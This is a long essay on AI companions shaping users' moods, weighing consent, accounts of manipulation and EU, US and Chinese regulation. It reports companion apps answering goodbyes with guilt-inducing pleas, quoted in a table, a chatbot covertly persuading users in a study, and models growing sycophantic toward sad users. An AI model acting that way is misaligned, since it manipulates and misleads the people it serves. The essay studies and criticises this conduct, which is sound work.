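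Some users seem to have noticed the hidden persuasion. Those exposed to it were slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. All participants had agreed at the start to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, so the study used a weak form of authorized deception.

None of this is very reassuring about moods. The chatbot could argue about basic income only when a conversation came near the subject, and it did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations. But every conversation has a tone, so a companion could try to change Ana's mood in every reply. The Facebook experiment secretly targeted feelings and had tiny effects, but it changed which posts people saw, not how a confidant spoke to them.

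### What Ana's permission should contain

Ana's one sentence is too vague for the companion to act on. It doesn't define "low", list what the companion may do, or specify when the permission ends. The help would continue for weeks and respond to her moods, so it needs the same kind of consent as the slower voice at night.

The user should first define what she means by "low". She might mean flat and irritable after work. She should exclude grief for her father and anger at her manager when he has earned it. On evenings when she feels either of those, the AI companion can ask what she wants.

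Next, Ana should choose the methods after trying each one openly. For the first two weeks, the companion could announce every attempt ("I'm going to try to cheer you up with something silly"), and she could reject any method that annoys her. After that, it could use the remaining methods without comment, so she would know which methods it might use but not when. She might keep jokes, old photos and suggestions to ring her sister. A slower voice or a warmer screen colour could stay only if she had noticed and liked it during those two weeks.

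Ana's existing instructions still ban untrue statements and selling, and saying "stop" still ends any attempt to change how she feels. She should also rule out unearned praise and anything meant to keep her talking, however much she enjoys them in the trial.

The permission also needs a condition that ends the secrecy early. If Ana seems low on ten evenings out of fourteen, the companion should tell her so and suggest that she talk to her doctor. She may be depressed, and regular jokes could keep her from noticing.

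Afterwards, Ana should be able to see everything the companion didn't tell her at the time, including its reading of her mood, its aim and its method. An entry in the log might read: "Tuesday, 9.40 p.m. You sent four one-word replies and said work was pointless. I thought you were feeling low. I brought up the goat video your sister sent, to cheer you up. You wrote more after that, but I don't know whether you felt better." Ana could add that she had only been tired. The log should also show when the companion judged her to be low and did nothing, because those judgments are about her too.

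The company should send her this log every week even if she doesn't ask, since she may not suspect anything. She could take it to her doctor, who would then know how many of her low evenings had passed without help. Someone outside the company should also be able to check the log. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so auditors can look for it by comparing its replies to the same prompts over time. An auditor could similarly test a companion's jokes and the speed of its voice, and compare the results with the log.

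Seeing the log might spoil some of the pleasure. After a month of reading it, Ana may start to wonder whether even the ordinary jokes are meant to lift her mood. If that bothers her more than the low evenings do, she can ask the companion to go back to announcing its attempts, or turn the feature off.

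## Telling relief from manipulation

Ana has allowed the system to cheer her up without announcing it, but not to use unearned praise or anything meant to keep her talking. She wants to rule out manipulation, which is easier to recognise than to define. A breathing exercise and a tearful plea not to log off can both change how she feels, but only the plea is manipulative, so changing her feelings isn't enough to make a reply manipulative.

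A company can't justify choosing whichever tone works best just by arguing that no reply is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a similar defence of surgeons. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and patients seem to agree more readily when they hear that 90 percent survive. The entry compares this defence to the case of a man on a packed subway train who takes the chance to shove a rival for a job out of the door. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse the shove.

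### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the person neither notices nor could easily find out. The paper argues that people who know about an influence can take it into account. If Ana knows that the company earns more from long chats, she can discount the companion's enthusiasm for starting another topic.

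People often manipulate each other openly. *(Online) Manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, cites a worker competing for a promotion who drinks in front of a rival, a recovering alcoholic, and offers her drinks, openly wanting her to relapse. In another of Klenk's examples, a Twitter user knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, and still ends up resentful. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but the worker in the promotion case didn't try to hide hers. Klenk adds that if manipulation works only on people who fail to notice it, victims seem partly responsible, and governments may prefer educating users to restraining companies.

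Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, which would make someone want a drink without any thought. A strict reading of this definition misses most of what people call manipulation, since the target of a guilt trip may think hard about what to do. A looser reading, which covers any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, includes frightening pictures of the effects of smoking and a smart outfit at a job interview. It would also include a lullaby, and therefore the companion's slower voice, even when Ana has asked for it.

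In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he fills him with false beliefs and groundless jealousy. Because the standard for emotions is whether they suit the situation, the account can distinguish calming a baseless panic from stirring up baseless guilt. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this view of manipulation as trickery the most influential one, but rejects it.

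Nagging is a counterexample to Noggle's account. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times a day doesn't deceive anyone, because the nagging will stop when the phone arrives. Noggle also judges manipulation by the manipulator's own view of which emotions are appropriate, which excuses sincere people. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He thinks her guilt is appropriate, yet he still seems to have manipulated her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which also suits chatbots better because it is unclear whether a chatbot has any view about when guilt is appropriate.

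The account of manipulation as pressure short of coercion easily explains why nagging is manipulative. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Iago and flatterers, however, manipulate people without threatening them with anything unpleasant, so most defenders of this account say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Their definition classifies the examples well, but it doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

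According to Klenk, both kinds of manipulator choose whatever method works and don't care whether it shows the other person any reasons to act or feel as the manipulator wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk calls this indifference, having dropped the earlier term "careless" because manipulators may plan with great care. The account covers even a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes, as well as systems that nobody designed to manipulate. For example, YouTube's "watch next" algorithm can manipulate viewers because its function is to keep them engaged and it doesn't choose videos in order to reveal reasons for watching them.

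The difficulty with this account is its breadth. Klenk accepts that parents who steer small children by whatever method works are manipulating them, but says this is often permissible. Ana's breathing exercise is a harder case. The companion chose it because it calms people, and it doesn't show her a reason to be calm. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is manipulation, even though she asked for it. Klenk could reply that the exercise clears her head so she can see that nothing is wrong. But some sedatives do this too, so the reply would excuse a great deal. Klenk acknowledges that the view risks classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

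### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The clearest evidence of manipulation by companion apps concerns the moment when users leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied this moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checking whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and still has time to respond.

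The researchers then tested six popular apps 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the companion's replies and agreed on nearly all of them. PolyBuzz answered manipulatively in 59 percent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. The study's main figure, 37.4 percent, is the average of these five. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), that the figure was much larger than anyone on the team had expected.

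The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the rate across all 1,200 farewells to 31 percent. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the researchers included it because they expected it to behave differently. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but not how many other apps do.

Some of the pleading may have come from characters that users had written to be possessive. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users create the characters on Character.ai. This explanation is less likely for Replika, which offers a single companion.

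The researchers followed this audit with three preregistered experiments. In one, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a specially built companion called Jessie. They sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
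|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
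| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic. The study reports that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×", measured in messages. The ratio is so large partly because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. The most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half of chatting, which hardly matters once but could add up for Ana, who says goodbye every night.

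Participants rated how angry, guilty and curious they felt after the reply, and how much they expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why the promise of "one more thing" kept people talking. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent short, angry replies such as "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

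The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43 percent replied politely, and one reassured the chatbot with "You have been more than enough."

The finding about guilt may not apply to established users. Participants had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier, whereas about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions, according to earlier research by De Freitas reported in the Harvard Gazette. A plea that annoys a new user could trouble Ana all evening. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found no difference in how well the "one more thing" reply worked after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. But it didn't test the guilt-inducing replies, and 15 minutes is very short compared with a year of daily conversations.

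In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange and rated the company behind it. On a 100-point scale of intention to stop using the app, the neutral farewell scored 46, restraint 74 and emotional neglect 70. The "one more thing" reply scored 43, no worse than the neutral farewell. The tactic that keeps people longest seems to do the least harm to a company's reputation. If companies respond to complaints alone, they will probably remove the crude pleas and keep the curiosity hooks.

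In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are poor at detecting this last tactic. But participants in the experiment rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell when researchers asked them about it. People may notice it less during a real conversation, or notice and not mind. Noticing seems to help. In a 2026 talk on *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

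### How manipulation arises without a script

The Harvard researchers don't know whether somebody at these companies wrote instructions to plead with departing users or whether the behaviour emerged in training. It could easily have emerged, because language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of stories in which lovers beg each other to stay. Developers then train the model further to favour replies that score well on some measure. If that measure were how many messages the user sends after a reply, training would make such hooks more common even if nobody at the company had asked for one. In the Harvard experiment, a neutral farewell would have scored 0.2 on this measure and "one more thing" 3.6, although participants didn't expect to enjoy the conversation more.

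Training on users' approval can cause a similar problem, because users rate a reply when they read it, before they know how following it will turn out. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

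Sycophancy also depends on what a model knows about the user's feelings. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and on 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. They first presented each post as a third person's story and asked for comment in five different wordings, taking the majority verdict, then presented the same post as the user's own message. In one post, a juror who recognised the defendant as a jerk from college kept quiet about the connection and pushed for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when judging a stranger. It was milder when the user was the juror, and milder still when it also knew that the user had been feeling sad.

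When the models addressed people directly, they dropped between 27.7 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 percent (Llama 3.3) of their critical verdicts on those people's behaviour. They much less often criticised the user after clearing a stranger for the same behaviour. GPT-4.1 classified the responses, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 140. The instructions might explain part of the gap, because the researchers explicitly asked for comment only in the third-person version, although people write such posts to invite a verdict.

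That objection doesn't apply to the results on emotion, because those compare responses with and without information about the user's mood. This information, given either as a background note or as an earlier message from the user, made most of the models more sycophantic. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase on the posts about behaviour was 17 to 25 percentage points. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. Often the models avoided judging the user rather than saying that the user had been right. All seven models have successors, which may behave differently.

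An AI companion that records Ana's moods would have this information whenever she wrote. Suppose she has been lonely for a week and mentions that she shouted at her sister. She needs to hear that she should apologise, but her loneliness would make a system like those in the study less likely to tell her so.

Susser and colleagues would probably not call this manipulation if nobody intended it. Under Klenk's later account, it could still be manipulation if the system's function is to win approval. The disagreement matters less once the company has measured the effect and kept it, because the effect is then no longer just a by-product.

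### Four cases

The accounts can be tested on four things Ana's companion might do:

- **Panic:** She asks for help during an attack, and it openly leads her through slow breathing.
- **Grief:** A week after her father's death she mentions him, and it steers her towards a favourite television series without saying why.
- **Flattery:** She is feeling low, and it tells her that her ordinary poem is brilliant.
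- **Goodbye:** She says goodnight, and it answers that it exists only for her and will be alone.

| Is it manipulation if manipulation is... | Panic | Grief | Flattery | Goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence? | No, she asked for it | Yes | Yes, unless she sees through it | Not if she recognises the tactic |
| Influence that gives no reasons? | Partly, since it works on her body but she chose it | Yes | Unclear, since it gives a false reason | Partly, since she may still think it over |
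| Causing faulty beliefs, desires or emotions? | No, it removes a baseless fear | Depends on what she needs to attend to | Yes, the praise is false | Yes, if the companion doesn't really suffer |
| Pressure? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Indifference to revealing reasons? | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the plea to a user who says goodbye, which most of them condemn at least in part. The hidden-influence account has trouble condemning it because the plea is so blatant. This is a serious weakness in a theory meant for online manipulation, since some companion apps make such pleas routinely. By contrast, only the broadest definitions count the breathing exercise in the panic case as manipulation, which is better evidence that those definitions are too broad than that the exercise is manipulative.

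Whether distracting Ana from her grief is manipulative depends on the details. If she has asked for an hour without thinking about her father, the distraction is open and doesn't misdirect her attention. But if the funeral is tomorrow and she hasn't written her speech, an unannounced distraction draws her away from something she needs to do. Noggle's standards explain this difference better than the other accounts.

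The hidden-influence account oddly implies that flattery stops being manipulation once the user recognizes it. Suppose Ana learns that the companion calls everyone's poems brilliant. On this account, the companion's praise no longer manipulates her, even if it still pleases her and she still submits the poem to a magazine. A companion that told her which lines were good would protect her better.

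Most of these definitions also don't depend on who benefits. Barnhill's does, because it requires that the influence typically or probably go against the person's own interests. On her view, praise that gets Ana through a bad evening might not be manipulation, but the same praise the day before her subscription renews might be. This seems right about the renewal, but too generous about the bad evening if anything Ana does later will depend on whether the poem is good.

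No definition handles all four cases well, but a company doesn't need one that does. Two of the faults the definitions cover, hiding an influence and giving no reasons for it, leave Ana knowing too little, and the company can often fix this by telling her about the influence and asking her permission. False beliefs, baseless guilt and penalties for leaving can harm her even when she knows about them, so they need a much better justification than a ticked consent box.

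### Whether consent can make manipulation acceptable

Consent can make even trickery acceptable. An audience pays a magician to deceive it, and people watch horror films to be afraid of things that don't exist. Ana could similarly choose a role-play character who begs her not to leave. She would know the begging was part of a story, and she could stop the story whenever she liked.

Outside a story, permission for guilt-inducing goodbyes undermines itself, because it depends on the user being free to withdraw it. Ana withdraws her consent for the evening by leaving, so if she lets the companion make leaving painful, she becomes less free to withdraw. Even in role-play, she needs a way to leave that the character can't respond to, such as a button that closes the conversation at once.

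It is less troubling for a user to permit flattery. Ana might say, "Tell me I'm wonderful tonight, I don't care if it's true." The praise might still cheer her up, as openly labelled placebos seem to help some people. But her request shouldn't cover praise for something she is about to act on, such as a business idea.

The company may also have obtained the consent through manipulation, which medical ethicists widely believe makes consent invalid. If the companion had flattered Ana for a month and then asked to manage her moods, her agreement would be suspect. One explanation is that manipulation reduces a person's autonomy, her ability to make her own decisions. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) describes manipulation as covertly subverting someone's decision-making power.

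*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that this assumes too much. A person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. The Harvard results support this to some extent. Most of the people who wrote back after a manipulative goodbye stayed a little longer, but they knew what they wanted and repeated that they were leaving.

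Flattery might therefore leave Ana's judgement intact, but neither she nor the company could easily tell whether it had. The company should remove that doubt by keeping the companion out of the decision. The company could ask her permission on a screen outside the conversation, in wording that stays the same whatever her mood. If she says no, the companion shouldn't raise the subject again.

### Conflicts of interest

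Even if the company asks neutrally, it may profit from the influence Ana permits. Medicine has faced this problem too. In 1976 a doctor in Los Angeles recommended that John Moore, who had leukaemia, have his spleen removed. After the operation, the doctor developed a commercially valuable cell line from Moore's cells. Moore returned for years to give samples without knowing about the doctor's financial interest. In 1990 the California Supreme Court held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose any research or financial interest that may affect his medical judgement.

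The problem was that Moore didn't know about an interest that gave his doctor reasons of his own to call him back. The court didn't say that doctors with financial interests can't obtain valid consent. Most doctors earn money from treating people, and patients know it.

A conflict of interest does more damage when consent gives the party asking for it more discretion. If Ana agrees to one particular breathing exercise that stops when she says so, the company has little room to favour itself, so its profit hardly matters. If she agrees to "whatever cheers me up", the company decides what counts as cheering up, how often she needs it and when she has had enough. Even full disclosure may not be enough then, because she can't check how the company's interest affects hundreds of small choices.

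How an app makes money is only a rough guide to its behaviour. PolyBuzz and Talkie carry advertising, so they can earn more when people stay longer, and they had the highest rates of manipulative goodbyes. But Chai also carries advertising, and it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such goodbyes. Replika and Character.ai had no advertising and fell in between. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from that of their other differences.

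Telling users about the conflict may also help less than it seems to. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in Karpas's report that almost all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this doesn't change how they respond to it. Knowing about the company's finances might make just as little difference. Ana could know why the company wants her to stay and still feel bad about leaving.

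### A duty of loyalty

Medicine also relies on a duty of loyalty because patients can't check most of what a doctor does for them. The American Medical Association's ethics code requires doctors to put patients' welfare above their own interests. This duty makes doctors responsible for protecting patients, who would have to protect themselves if medicine relied on disclosure alone.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed something similar for technology companies in 2017, arguing that those who operate AI agents should be "information fiduciaries" towards their users. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must by law act in good faith for a person who depends on them. Under such a duty, the company presumably couldn't use its record of Ana's low evenings to decide when to offer her a premium plan, and it would have to let her leave when she said goodnight.

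Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's general proposal in 2019. They pointed out that company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. They also imagined a doctor who earns most of his income by letting advertisers reach his patients. A duty of loyalty would not be enough to make anyone trust him. It would either forbid his way of making money or allow so much that it protected nobody and only made the business look respectable.

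The objection about shareholders can be answered fairly well. Directors must already obey laws that cost shareholders money, and a duty to users could be another such law. The objection about the business model is stronger, and it applies most clearly to apps that earn money from users' time or attention. A companion app with a flat subscription and no advertising could fulfil the duty more easily, though its owner would still want Ana to feel that she couldn't do without it.

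It is also unclear whether the company should be loyal to what Ana wants or to what is good for her. A loyal doctor sometimes tells a patient things she would rather not hear, and a loyal companion would do the same for Ana about the quarrel with her sister. But a company with a duty to promote Ana's well-being might claim that loyalty required calming her even after she had said "stop". Doctors made similar claims before informed consent became the rule. The duty should therefore limit how the company uses Ana's permission and never replace the need for it.

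Courts would also struggle to decide whether a warm reply was loyal. They could more easily enforce narrower duties, such as a duty not to discourage users from leaving. An inspector could say goodbye to each app 200 times and count the pleas to stay, as the Harvard researchers did. Sycophancy is harder to spot because the fault lies in what the companion leaves out, and a single conversation may look kind. The inspector could test for it with the method Li and colleagues used, giving the system the story of the quarrel twice, once as a stranger's and once as a lonely user's own, and checking whether it recommended an apology both times.

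## What laws and developers' rules allow

Some governments already impose duties that can be tested from outside the company. Since 15 July 2026, a company that offers AI companions to the public in China must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not keep talking to hold the user there. An inspector could check this by repeatedly saying goodbye to the app. Few other rules are so specific. Rules also differ in which influence they forbid, whether the user's consent changes anything, and who enforces them.

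### The EU's bans and their harm threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans two ways of influencing people, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second is exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. National authorities enforce them and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

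The ban on manipulative techniques applies only under certain conditions, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out in an analysis of the European Commission's draft guidelines. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. It must also be reasonably likely to cause her or someone else significant harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerability also requires distorted behaviour and likely significant harm.

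Both bans can apply even if nobody meant to distort anyone's behaviour. Inside Privacy quotes the Act as covering systems with "the objective, or the effect" of doing so, and DLA Piper adds that no human has to have intended to deceive. A company therefore couldn't defend an app that pleads with users not to leave just by showing that the pleading emerged in training.

These tests concern Ana's behaviour and only indirectly her feelings. Freshfields reports that the guidelines give mood-altering background audio or images as an example of a manipulative technique, but the system in that example influences behaviour, for instance by making people more anxious. Arthur Cox lists systems described in the guidelines as unlikely to cause significant harm, including companions designed to make users more engaged without manipulation or deception, music recommendations that avoid depressive songs,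 and subliminal techniques that encourage people to stop smoking.

The smoking example departs far from medical ethics, which forbids a doctor to treat a smoker subliminally without asking if the smoker is able to consent. The EU's bans allow secret influence that does no significant harm, so a companion could cheer Ana up without telling her or asking her permission. The threshold also makes it hard to act against manipulative goodbyes, because a plea that delays her leaving by a minute and a half does her no significant harm. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, recognise harm that accumulates over time, but a regulator would still have to show that months of such pleas had hurt her.

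Consent is not an element of either ban, but it matters indirectly, because someone who asks for a breathing exercise and knows what it does can still make informed decisions. The recitals also exempt lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, that meets medical standards such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. Ana's companion doesn't provide medical treatment, so this exemption doesn't cover it.

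The Act separately bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, anyone who uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it. Under the Act as adopted, this duty was to apply from August 2026. The Act also classes emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which carries heavier duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those heavier duties, but its proposal would not change the bans on manipulation and exploitation.

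All these provisions apply only to systems that infer emotion from biometric data, which includes tone of voice and typing rhythm but not the content of a message. They would not cover a product that worked from text alone, as PAIR did, however closely it tracked Ana's moods. If her employer gave her a companion that detected stress in her voice, her consent would not make it lawful.

### Twelve state laws in America

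By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most apply only to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Tobey and colleagues point out that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any bot that simulates human conversation. An email assistant that had gradually become Ana's confidant would be easier to regulate in those five states.

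All twelve laws require a clear notice that the user is talking to AI. Some require it once at the start, and others require repeated notices in long conversations. Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age, while several other states forbid this only with minors.

Every state also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Some states extend the protocol to severe emotional crises, violence or eating disorders. In Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, it must include further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon wants companies to base those steps on clinical best practice. The duty applies whether or not the user has agreed to it, much like the emergency exception in medicine. A referral is easy to justify because it gives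 the user information and lets her decide whether to act on it.

Limits on emotional manipulation mostly protect minors. Ten of the twelve states, all but New York and Rhode Island, impose extra duties on companies for users under 18. Typically, companies must take reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards that prolong use, and manipulation that makes a child dependent. Connecticut goes further and bars a company from offering a minor an AI companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the system is capable of certain harmful interactions.

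Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that Oregon and Washington restrict messages simulating abandonment only when the user is a minor. An adult user's companion in Oregon would have to tell her it was a machine and refer her to a crisis line if she seemed suicidal, but the state's companion law would not stop it from saying that it would be lonely without her.

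Adults can still turn to general consumer law. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). New York's attorney general can also seek up to $15,000 a day for violations of the state's existing AI companion law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The Federal Trade Commission has moved more slowly. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of their AI companions, but nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

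### New York's twelve banned features

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines twelve unsafe features. Some concern obvious dangers such as encouraging suicide, secrecy or drug abuse. Several others are forms of deliberate emotional influence:

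- suggesting that the system is alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal relationship with the user
- offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, whether or not the user asked for them
- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what she wrote
- using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago.

The law covers any generative system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, so it includes general-purpose assistants as well as companions. It exempts tools that serve a narrow business or technical purpose and can't discuss anything else.

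A minor's consent makes no difference, and the bill has no exception for a parent's permission. Any contract term that waives the company's liability is void. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

The law also depends little on an adult's consent. The company may offer these features only after it has checked the user's age by an approved method, and a user's own statement that she is an adult isn't enough. Until then, every user gets the child's version (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). Once Ana passes the check, this law no longer stops the company from flattering her or making emotional appeals. The company doesn't have to ask whether she wants either, even though proving her age isn't the same as agreeing to be influenced.

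Suppose instead that Ana were 16. If she asked for help during a panic attack, the companion could lead her through slow breathing, since that responds directly to her request. It probably couldn't ask the next morning how the night had gone, because that would be an unprompted question about her emotions and would draw on personal information from an earlier session. Asking later whether an exercise helped is one of the better safeguards a companion can offer, so for teenagers the law would rule out harmful practices and some useful ones.

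Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, has raised similar problems. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet containing peanuts, the chatbot might not be allowed to take the allergy into account. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. Because the law applies to behaviour "at any point" in a conversation, a single unexpected reply might also make the company liable. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says that companies may have to restrict homework and tutoring tools and that the law's vague wording raises free-speech concerns.

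California took a different approach in a law signed in September 2026. It generally requires companies to take reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. A California company whose chatbot occasionally behaves harmfully can cite its precautions in its defence, while a New York company may not be able to. But New York's rule is easier to test from outside, because an inspector needs only the chatbot's replies. The New York rule would work better with a narrower list of prohibited behaviours, limited to things like emotional appeals when a user says goodbye, and with an exception for remembering safety information.

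### Rules about therapy

At least eight states have separate laws on chatbots that provide mental health care or claim to. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. Of the first three, Illinois restricts the software most. It bans AI systems from any therapeutic communication with clients in therapy, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Several of the laws on AI companions also forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals. Connecticut restricts companions that could offer mental health services to minors.

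These rules depend heavily on how a company describes its product. A slow breathing exercise may be unlawful from a system sold as a therapist but lawful from one sold as a friend, even though it affects Ana's breathing in the same way. The distinction makes some sense, because people expect a "therapist" to have training and a duty of care. But it also gives companies a reason to sell emotional support as friendship, for which no profession has set standards.

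### China's duty to calm

China's cyberspace regulator and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and similar tools are exempt if they don't do this.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules that prohibit companies from catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships. Companies also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Unlike the American limits, these apply to users of every age. Companies must remind users of the time after two hours of uninterrupted conversation,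 and remind those who seem dependent that they are talking to AI.

A company may share a user's conversations with third parties if she explicitly consents, and may train models on sensitive information in them if she consents to that separately. The ban on emotional manipulation has no similar exception for consent. This difference is reasonable because a user can understand a request to share her messages far better than a request to be manipulated.

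The Measures also require some emotional influence. When a user shows extreme emotions, the company must generate calming content and encourage her to seek help. If it detects a threat to her life or a major loss of property, it must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. Ana's elated spells could trigger both duties: her companion would have to try to calm her after she had told it to stop, and her spending might require the company to message her sister without asking Ana first. Contacting her sister could save Ana's life in an overdose, but during a spell the company would be acting on signs that are usually false alarms, and no doctor or court would check its judgement.

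Fines are low, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can order a company to stop the service. Companies must also file safety assessments before launch and when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores have to verify the filing before they list the app.

The companies behind Doubao and Qwen, the country's two biggest consumer AI apps, responded by shutting down the apps' user-made characters around the day the rules took effect. Just Security describes users mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, and others angry at losing a companion of two years with ten days' notice. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, sent its users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. The Measures didn't explicitly require these shutdowns for adults, but the companies had to guess what "ongoing emotional interaction" includes. The shutdowns hurt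 the users most attached to their companions, although the rule was meant to protect them from attachment.

The table shows how three of these sets of rules apply to things Ana's companion might do. Where the wording is vague, the answers are only the most likely ones.

| What the companion does | EU | New York, if Ana were 16 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads a breathing exercise she asked for | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
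| Asks the next morning how she slept after a panic attack | Allowed | Probably banned | Allowed |
| Calls her ordinary poem brilliant | Allowed unless it is likely to lead to significant harm | Banned | Banned if it amounts to excessive catering |
| Says at goodbye that it exists only for her | Allowed unless it is likely to lead to significant harm | Banned | Banned if it obstructs her exit |
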